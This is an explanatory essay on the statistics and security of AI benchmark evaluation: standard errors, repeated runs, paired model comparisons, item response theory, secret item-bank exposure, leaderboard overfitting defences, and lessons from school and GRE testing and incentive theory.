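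New York City's schools are much larger, but results still vary more from year to year in the smaller ones. *Sample Size And Volatility In School Accountability Systems*, from the Shanker Institute, an American education think tank, compared the share of pupils rated proficient in 2013 and 2014. The share changed by an average of 6.7 percentage points in schools with fewer than 200 tested pupils and 4.5 in those with at least 500. The institute says small schools are therefore more likely to receive rewards or punishments by chance.

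### One model instead of sixty pupils

Evaluating a single AI model doesn't involve sampling pupils, so the pupil term disappears. Most of the reason for matrix sampling also disappears, because a model doesn't tire after two hours as a child does. It can answer all 1,600 items in a sample if the evaluator can afford to run and mark them.

A model may still answer the same item differently on different attempts, because developers usually build some randomness into how it chooses its words. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right on a single run. $V$ is the variance of $x_i$ between items, and $W$ is the average of $x_i(1-x_i)$, the variance between runs on the same item. With $n$ items and $R$ runs of each,

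$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{W}{R}\right)}$$

This version omits the finite population correction, which would multiply $V$ but not $W$. With one run, $V+W$ equals $p(1-p)$, which gives the original formula. Adding items reduces the error from both $V$ and $W$, but adding runs reduces only the error from $W$.

Miller works through a case in which the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. Repeated runs may help less on real items. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on 79.7% of the problems. Unlimited runs could therefore narrow the margin of error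 by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

With the median figure, a single run on 400 items has a standard error of 2.3 points for the model that scores 70%. Endless repetition on the same items would reduce this to 2.0, while a single run on 1,600 items would reduce it to 1.15. Repetition would help more if models gave more varied answers. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps variation low, and most of their problems were either easy or far too hard for a given model.

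Two sets of items with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between items and between repeated runs of the same item. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, separates these two kinds of variation statistically. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%: answering questions about small tables of data and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the logic task. An evaluator with money to spare should therefore spend it on more items for the table task and more runs for the logic task.

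Extra items usually cost more than extra runs, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating problems becomes worthwhile on their benchmark once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Counting every run as a new item is a mistake, because the 495 answers that each model gave to 99 problems would then produce a margin of error about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems.

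Other errors remain however many items the evaluator adds. Evaluators often use a second AI model as a judge to mark written answers, and scores vary with the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a standard error that includes a term for the judge, which does not shrink as items are added. If the choice of judge typically moves a score by 2 points, for example, increasing the number of items from 400 to 1,600 reduces the total standard error only from 3.0 to 2.3 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of benchmark scores, which also depend on the wording of the instructions given to the model. Benchmark publishers rarely measure that dependence, and the usual error bars leave it out.

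### Two models on the same items

Most people who look at a leaderboard want to know which model is better. The evaluator can give both models the same sample of items or draw a separate sample for each. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the values of $p(1-p)$ for models A and B, and let $r$ be the correlation between their item scores. This correlation is high when both models tend to fail the same items. If both answer the same $n$ items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

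$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{same}}=\sqrt{\frac{v_A+v_B-2r\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{n}}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}}$$

The term containing $r$ drops out when each model gets a separate draw. Suppose A scores 70% and B scores 74% on 400 items from the bank of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.5. The 95% margin on the difference is about 4.3 points if they answer the same items and 6.1 points if they answer separate draws. The 4-point gap is smaller than both margins, so neither test establishes that B is better. Establishing a gap of that size would take about 460 shared items, or about 880 items per model with separate draws.

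A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The variance of the difference between two models' scores on shared items was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 for two models of similar ability.

Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs usually matters more than variation between items. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding, which concerns a single model's score. Item difficulty accounts for most of the error in that score, but much of this error cancels out when we subtract another model's score on the same items. The remaining error is mostly variation between runs, so repeating the test can help a great deal. In Wang's example, two models each score around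 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest gap detectable by analyzing their scores separately is about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Testing every pair of models on a leaderboard can produce some differences by chance. *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical rules, has 28 models and therefore 378 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair separately at the usual 5% level would still find about 19 differences. After correcting for this, Epstein (2026) could separate 154 of the pairs. The ranking scores used at most 137 questions per model, and even the gap between 92.7% and 82.2% at the top was too small to separate the models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's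 paired method to a single test of whether any of several models differ.

When comparing models, it is therefore better to give every model the same items, whereas in school assessment each pupil can get a different paper. The items can still be drawn at random and kept unpublished, but each reuse gives another developer a chance to see them.

### Linking different tests

An evaluator who uses new items each year cannot always give old and new models the same test. If both tests are random draws from one bank, their scores are comparable on average, but one draw may be harder than the other by luck. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of each item. In the version that several AI researchers use, the probability of a correct answer is

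$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the examinee's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a$, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. A simpler version sets $a$ to 1 for every item.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the procedure in two stages. In the first, calibration, the evaluator estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from many examinees' answers. In the second, a new examinee can answer a small selection of those items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) keeps the difficulty and discrimination estimates fixed in the second stage and estimates the new model's ability as the value that makes its right and wrong answers most likely.

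For example, suppose that $a$ is 1 for every item. Model A scores 70% on a test whose items all have a difficulty of 0, which gives it an ability of 0.85. Model B scores 65%, but on items with a difficulty of 0.5, so its ability is 1.12. Its expected score on model A's test is about 75%.

This works only if something connects the two tests. If we added 1 to every ability and every difficulty, all the probabilities would stay the same, so the answers to one test cannot fix the scale for another. Examiners usually solve this with anchor items, which appear in both tests. Childs and Jaciw describe a Kentucky mathematics test from the 1990s in which every pupil answered six common items plus two of another 24. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, the technical manual of an American testing programme, describes shorter tests that sample the same content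 as the main test, with results on the same scale.

An anchor item has to be equally difficult for everyone of the same ability, but it may not be. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of one benchmark. Its anchors are the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages, and it tests whether the other items have become relatively easier or harder. Leaks cause a similar problem. If a model has memorised the anchor items, its new test will look harder than it is, and the correction will overestimate the model's ability.

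Calibration also needs many examinees. Childs and Jaciw put the requirement at several hundred answers per item, which is easy to meet in a national school test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the number of available models can be small compared with the number of items. To get more information from each model, the paper's method uses both whether the answer was right and, where evaluators have access to them, the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. Calibrating a secret item bank also requires showing the items to every model used.

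Question writers' estimates of difficulty are a poor substitute for calibration. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 AI models.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) states a further assumption, that one dominant ability must account for most of the results. A single number for ability would mislead a buyer if one model were much better at algebra and another at geometry.

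The evidence that IRT improves on simpler methods is mixed. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that IRT recovers the true ranking better than plain averages when models have answered different items of unequal difficulty. But the simulated data outside language tasks came from the kind of model IRT assumes, which favours IRT. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used IRT to pick the most informative items from a benchmark and checked whether they reproduced the ranking from the full set. The chosen items did not reliably beat a random selection at any size tested, starting from 50 items. This was a fairly easy test, because random selections already came close to the full ranking, but it suggests that an evaluator with a good item bank loses little by drawing from it at random.

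### From the bank to real work

All of these standard errors measure uncertainty in generalizing from the sample to the bank, or to a larger set of items like those in the bank. If the model answers all 10,000 items, the evaluator knows its score on the bank exactly, apart from variation between runs. NIST calls this score "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", the score the model would get on the broader universe of similar questions. If the 10,000 items were a random draw from that universe, a score of 70% would estimate generalized accuracy with a standard error of about 0.5 points, calculated without the finite population correction.

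If the bank is not representative, the error can be far larger, and sampling more items from it won't reveal the error. Suppose that 90% of a software bank is small bug fixes, which a model completes 75% of the time, and 10% is larger jobs, which it completes 40% of the time. The model's score on the whole bank is 71.5%. If small fixes make up only 30% of programmers' real work, its success rate on that work is 50.5%. A random sample of 1,600 items would estimate the bank score to within about 2 points, but the bank score is itself 21 points higher than the success rate on real work.

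An evaluator who knows the real proportions can weight the results to match. This removes the bias, but a sample of 400 would include only about 40 larger jobs, and those would count for 70% of the result. The standard error would rise from about 2.3 to 5.5 points. Drawing more of the larger jobs to begin with would be better. Weighting cannot help if the bank contains no larger jobs.

Bean and colleagues found in their review that few benchmarks offer even a partly random sample of their domain. Most benchmark makers used other methods, often more than one, so the figures below overlap.

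| How the items were chosen | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: choosing items strategically from a defined range of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: taking items that meet set rules from a larger collection | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: using data that is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: drawing items by chance from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% | 7.0% |

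Targeted selection can be sensible, for instance to include rare but important tasks. But it does not justify using the usual standard error for the whole domain, because the items are not a random sample of it. In any case, only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request. At least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, appeared in 40.7%. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so its findings may not apply to the private tests that companies use.

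A random draw from the domain also requires someone to define what the domain contains. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In schools, an examiner can check an item bank against the written national curriculum, but there is no equivalent document for "reasoning". For practical work, an evaluator could define a narrower population, such as every software fault that a group of companies repaired last year, and draw from that. Zhou and colleagues instead took the most recent public problems on a programming website, and they acknowledge that treating these as a random draw from a larger population is an idealisation.

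Epstein likewise states that the clinical benchmark's margins of error treat its questions as a random sample of the precise, checkable rules that one general practitioner would write, not of clinical practice. A doctor choosing a model would have to judge separately how closely the questions resemble a day's consultations.

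## How long a secret item bank lasts

The formulas so far describe a single test. An evaluator who draws every test from the same bank gradually exposes the bank, because a model has to read an item to answer it. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can keep a copy of everything the evaluator sends. Even a developer that never looks at an item can learn something from repeated scores.

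### Exposure after repeated draws

Suppose that the evaluator draws $n$ items at random from a bank of $N$ for each test and returns them to the bank afterwards. A given item has a chance of $1-n/N$ of escaping any one draw. The draws are independent, so its chance of escaping all of the first $T$ draws is $(1-n/N)^T$. The expected exposure of the bank after $T$ tests is therefore

$$E_T=1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^T$$

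Suppose a developer keeps every item, works out the answers and trains its next model on them. In the worst case, the model correctly answers every item it has seen and does no better than before on the rest. If its true score is $p$, its expected score on the next test is $p+(1-p)E_T$. The table shows the results for draws of 400 items from a bank of 10,000 and a true score of 70%.

| Tests taken by the developer's earlier models | Exposure | Expected score on the next test |
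|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 34% | 80.1% |
| 25 | 64% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 87% | 96.1% |

After two tests, the inflation of 2.4 points is already larger than the standard error of 2.2. A model that memorises imperfectly would gain less.

A larger bank hardly improves precision, but it lasts much longer. With 100,000 items, about 10% of the bank would be exposed after 25 tests, and the model would score 72.9%. Longer tests expose the bank faster. Drawing 1,600 items from the bank of 10,000 halves the standard error but exposes half the bank in four tests.

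The evaluator could instead retire each item after one use. A bank of 10,000 items would then last for 25 tests of 400 items each, and no model would be tested on an item that its developer had already seen. After that, the evaluator would have to write 400 new items for every test. Retiring items also rules out anchor items, so comparisons between years would depend on the draws being equally hard on average.

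### Inflation without a leak

Suppose a developer trains 30 candidate models, all with a true score of 70%. An evaluator scores them on the same 400 items, and the developer publishes only the best result. If the bank is very large, the standard error is 2.3 points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 74.7%. That is a gain of 4.7 points, even though nobody has seen an item and the winning model is no better than the other 29. The gain would be 3.5 points with ten candidates and 5.7 with a hundred.

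The gain is smaller if the candidates fail the same items, because they are then lucky or unlucky together. If their item scores correlate at $r$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the gain from 4.7 points to 2.9.

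Candidates usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. On fresh items, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its true gain by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. If real differences among the 30 candidates are as large as the noise, the winner will score about 6.6 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be due to noise.

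Leaderboards select winners in the same way, even if every developer submits only one model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, re-ranking the models on each set, and measuring how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the leader's score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the adjustment lowered the two joint leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the items private does not reduce this inflation.

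Developers can increase the bias by trying many private variants on a leaderboard before publishing one. An evaluator can remove it by retesting the winner on a new draw and reporting only that score, but this uses up another 400 items.

### Rationing the feedback

A developer can gain more by using each score to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which participants submit answers to a fixed set of questions. A participant who knows nothing submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the roughly half that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote among them. With 4,000 scored questions and 400 submissions, the final set would score about 57%, although its answers to any other questions would still be guesses. On an ordinary leaderboard with $n$ items, the error from this kind of attack can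 grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ submissions.

The reusable holdout is one defence. A holdout is a set of data that nobody uses for training, which here means the secret items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout. The developer also has practice items from the same source. Suppose that the threshold is 4 points:

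- A model scores 72% on the practice items and 70% on the secret ones. The gap is below the threshold, so the program reports 72%, which the developer already knew.
- Another model scores 85% on the practice items and 71% on the secret ones. The program reports roughly 71%, after adding some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out its exact value. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. With high probability, every answer it gives is close to the true score, even if the developer chooses each model based on earlier answers. The number of models tested can grow exponentially with the number of secret items, provided that few models score much higher on the practice items than their true scores.

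Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 secret examples with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When they used an ordinary holdout both to choose variables and to score the classifier, its measured accuracy was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overestimate. However, a developer whose model had memorised the practice items would soon exhaust the method's budget, so the method suits AI evaluation only if the practice items are also fairly new.

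The Ladder releases even less. It gives a participant a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points, the score can improve at most 50 times between 0 and 100%, so an attacker can learn little. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best score grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which rises very slowly with the number of submissions $k$. The drawback is that a participant whose model misses the margin can't tell whether it is slightly better than their previous best or much worse.

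These guarantees require very large tests. The table applies the published formulas to 100 candidate models, with an error of at most 5 points at 95% confidence.

| Method | What it guarantees | Secret items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring, with all candidates chosen beforehand | Every score | About 1,700 |
| The Ladder | The best score so far | About 280,000 |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of ten | Every score, until the budget runs out | About 55 million |

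These are worst-case figures, and both methods worked with far fewer items in experiments. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a contest website, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred there, so the Ladder had little to correct. They attribute this to people responding only to clear improvements, and so already behaving as if the Ladder were in place.

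That protection is incomplete. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found a similar weakness in leaderboards that report several criteria, because a model can set a record in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. When it revealed every result that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks, the attacker did so in 95%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than an evaluator running a private test would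 need to allow.

Both methods also assume that the developer learns nothing except scores. Neither helps if the developer has copied the items.

### What test agencies learned from theft

Human examinees copy items too. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an American admissions test for postgraduate study. In 1993 its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced a computer-adaptive version, in which the computer chooses each question based on the examinee's answers so far. Students could take it almost any day, whereas the paper test ran four times a year with new questions each time.

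In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the adaptive test and remember as many questions as they could. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that 20 employees, each sitting the test once, brought back 70% to 80% of the questions. By the exposure formula, if their selections had been independent, each would have needed to remember only about 7% of the pool. ETS suspended the test for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller proportion of students. It also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 and agreed not to do it again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

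A year before the launch, ETS's own test developers predicted that groups would share the questions they remembered, according to court papers cited in *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. ETS nevertheless used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994. *The Test No One Needs* (1995), a critical commentary in Education Week, says ETS kept its pools small because the adaptive test already cost about twice as much to run as the paper one.

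ETS added more pools and hundreds of extra questions, but the problem continued. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes students in China, South Korea and Taiwan who posted memorised questions online and greatly improved their scores on the verbal section. ETS began redesigning the test but abandoned the revision after four years and $12 million because it couldn't provide enough seats, according to The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped*.

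Test agencies also limit how often each item appears. Adaptive tests need such caps because the computer keeps choosing the most informative items. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the widely used Sympson-Hetter method, which might, for example, stop any item from reaching more than 20% of examinees. Van der Linden and Veldkamp, in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, found that limiting exposure caused a negligible loss of precision with items from the Law School Admission Test.

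However, a 20% cap would have no effect on a simple random draw, because drawing 400 items from 10,000 already gives each item only a 4% chance of appearing. Items become exposed through repeated draws. Caps also do little against organised theft. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that the damage could be very severe, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. Of the three methods compared, the one using Sympson-Hetter caps was the most vulnerable.

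Many agencies therefore rotate several pools. Wang et al. (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, note that this makes it necessary to check that scores from different pools mean the same thing. Rotation alone would help an AI evaluator only slightly. If 25 tests of 400 items each all draw from one bank of 10,000, a developer will on average have already seen 36% of the items in each test. If the evaluator splits the bank into five pools and uses each for five tests in a row, the figure is 33%. With 25 pools of 400, each used once, it falls to zero, but that is the same as retiring every item after one use.

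### Finding the items that leaked

Agencies look for leaks by monitoring how examinees' answers change over time. Liu and colleagues' method flags an item if the proportion of wrong answers falls. When they applied it to 2,905 items from a real test, it flagged 32, which they took as a sign that the test was fairly secure. But at the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the method should have flagged about 145 items even if none had leaked, so the result is weak evidence about how many had. This approach would also work badly for AI models, because newer models get more items right whether or not the items have leaked.

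Another approach compares an examinee's answers on items suspected of having leaked with their answers on the other items. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* cites a method that, when 15 of the 28 items had leaked, caught 80% of examinees with advance knowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. An AI evaluator can make this comparison more easily than most exam boards, because it can record which items it has sent to which developer. Random selection also makes used and unused items equally hard on average.

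After 25 tests from the bank of 10,000, a new draw of 400 would contain about 256 items the developer had seen and 144 it had not. If training had raised the model's score on the seen items from 70% to 85%, the gap between seen and unseen items would be more than three standard errors and easy to spot. A 5-point rise would usually go unnoticed while adding about 3 points to the overall score. The evaluator could avoid this inflation by reporting only the score on the 144 unseen items, but the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.8 points.

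*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which presents a language benchmark with private items, notes that contamination cannot be undone and that the risk grows as a benchmark ages. An evaluator who detects that a developer has trained on an item can only stop using it for that developer's models.

### What the remedies cost

A usable item for a high-stakes exam costs $1,500 to $2,000, according to Gierl, Armoush and colleagues. At $2,000 each, a bank of 10,000 items would cost $20 million. The table compares the remedies for this bank.

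| Remedy | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Double the bank but keep returning items | Exposure after 25 tests falls from 64% to 40% | $20 million |
| Retire every item after one use | 25 tests without a repeated item | Nothing at first, then $800,000 per test |
| Rotate five pools | Average share of seen items falls from 36% to 33% | Little, apart from checking that the pools are equally hard |
| Report only unused items | Removes the gain from memorising old items | No new items, but a larger standard error |
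| Use the Ladder | Limits what developers can learn from scores | No new items, but less feedback for developers |
| Test each developer twice a year, not monthly | Exposure after two years falls from 62% to 15% | Slower results for new models |

Retiring items after one use is much more efficient than building a larger bank and reusing its items. If all developers' models are tested on the same 400 items at the same time, one set can be enough for the whole leaderboard. With two tests a year and single-use items, the original bank would last over 12 years, though items that old might no longer represent the domain.

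More realistic items would cost far more. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) examined the costs of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American survey of school pupils. Writing and reviewing a multiple-choice or similar item cost $1,000 to $2,500, and an item based on an extended scenario cost $6,000 to $20,000. At the midpoint, 400 scenario items would cost $5.2 million. About half of new items failed their trials with pupils, and the trials cost about $36,500 per item, which was unusually high. An AI evaluator could run trials much more cheaply, and keep the items secret, by using models with public weights on its own computers.

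The same survey typically uses an item in four rounds, so about three quarters of the items in any round have been used before. This is tolerable when different pupils take part each time and have little reason to pass questions on. But an AI developer that kept every item would have seen three quarters of the test. A model that can answer 70% of new items could then score 92.5% overall if it got all the old ones right.

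In 1994 John Katzman, who founded the test-preparation company Princeton Review, proposed adding thousands of already published questions to the GRE's bank to avoid writing so many new ones. In a passage archived by Elon University, he argued that students couldn't memorise and share enough answers from a bank of 10,000 questions to matter, though a language model could memorise enough of them.

Computer programs can also generate items from templates, for example by changing the numbers in a word problem. The National Academies cite an estimate that this becomes cost-effective once a tester needs about 173 to 247 items on one narrow topic. But *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* warns that testers have to control the exposure of templates as well as items. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a model may do well on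 a new item because its training data contained many others with the same structure. If 50 templates produced all 10,000 items, a single draw of 400 would almost certainly include items from every template.

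## Incentive theory: when an unpredictable test improves preparation

Secret or fresh items are worth their cost only if examinees prepare differently when they can't predict the test. Economists have mostly studied this as a problem of pay, in which an employer sees part of a worker's output and must decide what to reward. Their models suggest that unpredictability broadens preparation when covering the whole domain takes little effort relative to the reward, but can make people prepare less when it takes a lot.

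### Effort moves to what counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills tested.

Suppose a teacher has two tasks, teaching basic skills and teaching pupils to think, and the burden of the work depends only on the total attention it takes. If basic skills earn a bonus and nobody can measure thinking, the teacher will put every hour into basic skills, because an hour on either task is equally tiring but only one is rewarded with a bonus. On a fixed wage, a teacher who enjoys the job up to a point will work that much anyway and divide the time as the school asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential,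 the fixed wage is better than any bonus of this kind, even when the teacher doesn't mind risk.

The result changes if one task makes the other easier. If children who read fluently also learn to argue more easily, a bonus for reading helps both. A school could also give the two tasks to different teachers and reward only the teacher whose work it can measure.

Drawing items at random from the whole curriculum makes more of a teacher's work count towards the score. But it gives teachers no reason to teach anything the examiner would never draw.

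### Ten topics, one of them tested

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared examiners to traffic police. If drivers know where the patrol car is, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. Hiding the car slows them along the whole road if the expected fine is large enough. If it isn't, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce which stretch they are patrolling so that drivers at least slow down there.

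The same reasoning applies to a test. Suppose that a course has ten topics, each takes a pupil one unit of effort to learn, and the examiner tests one of them. A pupil who knows the tested topic earns a reward $R$, measured in the same units. If the examiner announces the topic, the pupil learns it once $R$ reaches 1 and ignores the other nine. If the examiner draws the topic at random and keeps it secret, learning any one topic brings an expected reward of $R/10$, so the pupil learns all ten if $R$ is at least 10 and none if it is lower.

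The examiner can also publish a shorter list and draw from it in secret.

| Reward | Topics learned if the examiner announces one | Secret draw from a list of five | Secret draw from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

With a reward of 7, the best list would have seven topics. A longer list would offer too little reward for each topic, and a shorter one would leave out topics that the pupil would be willing to learn.

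A longer test doesn't change the threshold if the total reward stays the same. If the examiner tests two topics instead of one and gives a reward of $R/2$ for each, every topic is twice as likely to appear but earns half as much. More items make the score more precise, but they don't give the pupil a stronger reason to learn the whole course.

Pupils also differ in how much effort learning takes. Suppose the reward is 10 and, in the same units, the effort of learning a topic is 0.5 for 20 pupils and 2 for another ten. Under a secret draw, the first group learns all ten topics, 200 in total, and the second learns none. Announcing the topic would get all 30 pupils to learn it, but the total would be only 30. Lazear concludes that examiners should concentrate incentives on pupils who find learning hard by telling them exactly what the test requires. A school that cares most about its weakest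 pupils might therefore reject a secret draw even though it raises the average.

### Hedging against the draw

The idea that uncertainty makes people study broadly is much older than these models. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham proposed keeping the content of civil service tests unpredictable, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". In 2004, after English hospitals had been gaming published lists of performance indicators, Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in hospital assessment, by analogy with unseen exams. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes both proposals.

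Ederer and colleagues asked when this works. Their worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces equal pay for both, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can instead toss a coin to decide which task will earn the bonus, and reveal the result after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of each, as insurance. When only one task pays and the worker does some of both, the gap between the efforts is

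$$e_1-e_2=\frac{\ln\lambda}{r\beta}$$

Here $e_1$ is effort on the easier task, $e_2$ is effort on the harder one, $\lambda$ is how many times as burdensome the harder task is, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\beta$ is the rate of the bonus. If the harder task is 20% more burdensome and $\beta$ is 1, a worker with $r=1$ puts 71% of the effort into the easier task, and a worker with $r=4$ puts in 55%. A worker with $r$ of 0.4 or less ignores the harder task and bets that the coin will pick the easier one.

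The lottery has a price, because people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues proved that three conditions are all necessary for it to beat an announced scheme:

- The worker must know something about the tasks that the employer doesn't. Otherwise the employer could simply pay more for the harder one.
- The worker must dislike risk enough to hedge.
- The employer must value balanced work enough to justify the extra pay.

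An AI evaluator probably meets the first condition, since developers know better than anyone which scores they can raise with little effort. The second is less certain, because a developer with many products can withstand one bad result. The third holds for a model that people will use for many kinds of work.

However, hedging matters less on tests. In the model, more effort on one task always brings more pay, but a pupil who already knows a topic gains nothing by studying it again. This is why the pupil in the ten-topic example learns everything despite having no fear of risk.

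Published rules can also encourage balanced effort. Ederer and colleagues considered only simple pay rules that add up a worker's results with fixed weights. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published rule could give the same incentives at lower cost, but think workers would struggle to understand it. Some published rules that favour balance are quite simple, such as ranking models by their weakest subject. That ranking would depend on fewer items, however.

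In a variant, the employer chooses which task to reward after seeing the results, instead of drawing it beforehand. This produces more balanced work and imposes less risk, because the employer is more likely to choose a neglected task. Examinees, however, would have to trust an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the scores. Allen's lottery of school measures avoids this requirement.

### One test to reward, another to measure

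In 2009, the education economist Eric Hanushek proposed that American states build a large and varied item bank and draw each year's test from it at random, so that teaching to the test would be the same as teaching well. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that the result would depend on how the states wrote the items.

The states could follow normal practice, giving item writers strict guidelines and running trials to establish each item's difficulty. Scores would then be comparable from year to year, but the items would resemble one another, and Neal expects that coaching companies would soon work out the guidelines. Or the states could encourage writers to experiment with formats and ban trials. Coaching would be much harder, but nobody could tell whether a higher average meant better pupils or easier questions, so examiners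 could only rank pupils who sat the same paper.

Neal would therefore run two tests. A conventional test with no consequences for teachers would track standards, and a second test, with new items in unfamiliar formats, would determine rewards. Professors do something similar when they write new questions each year and grade on a curve.

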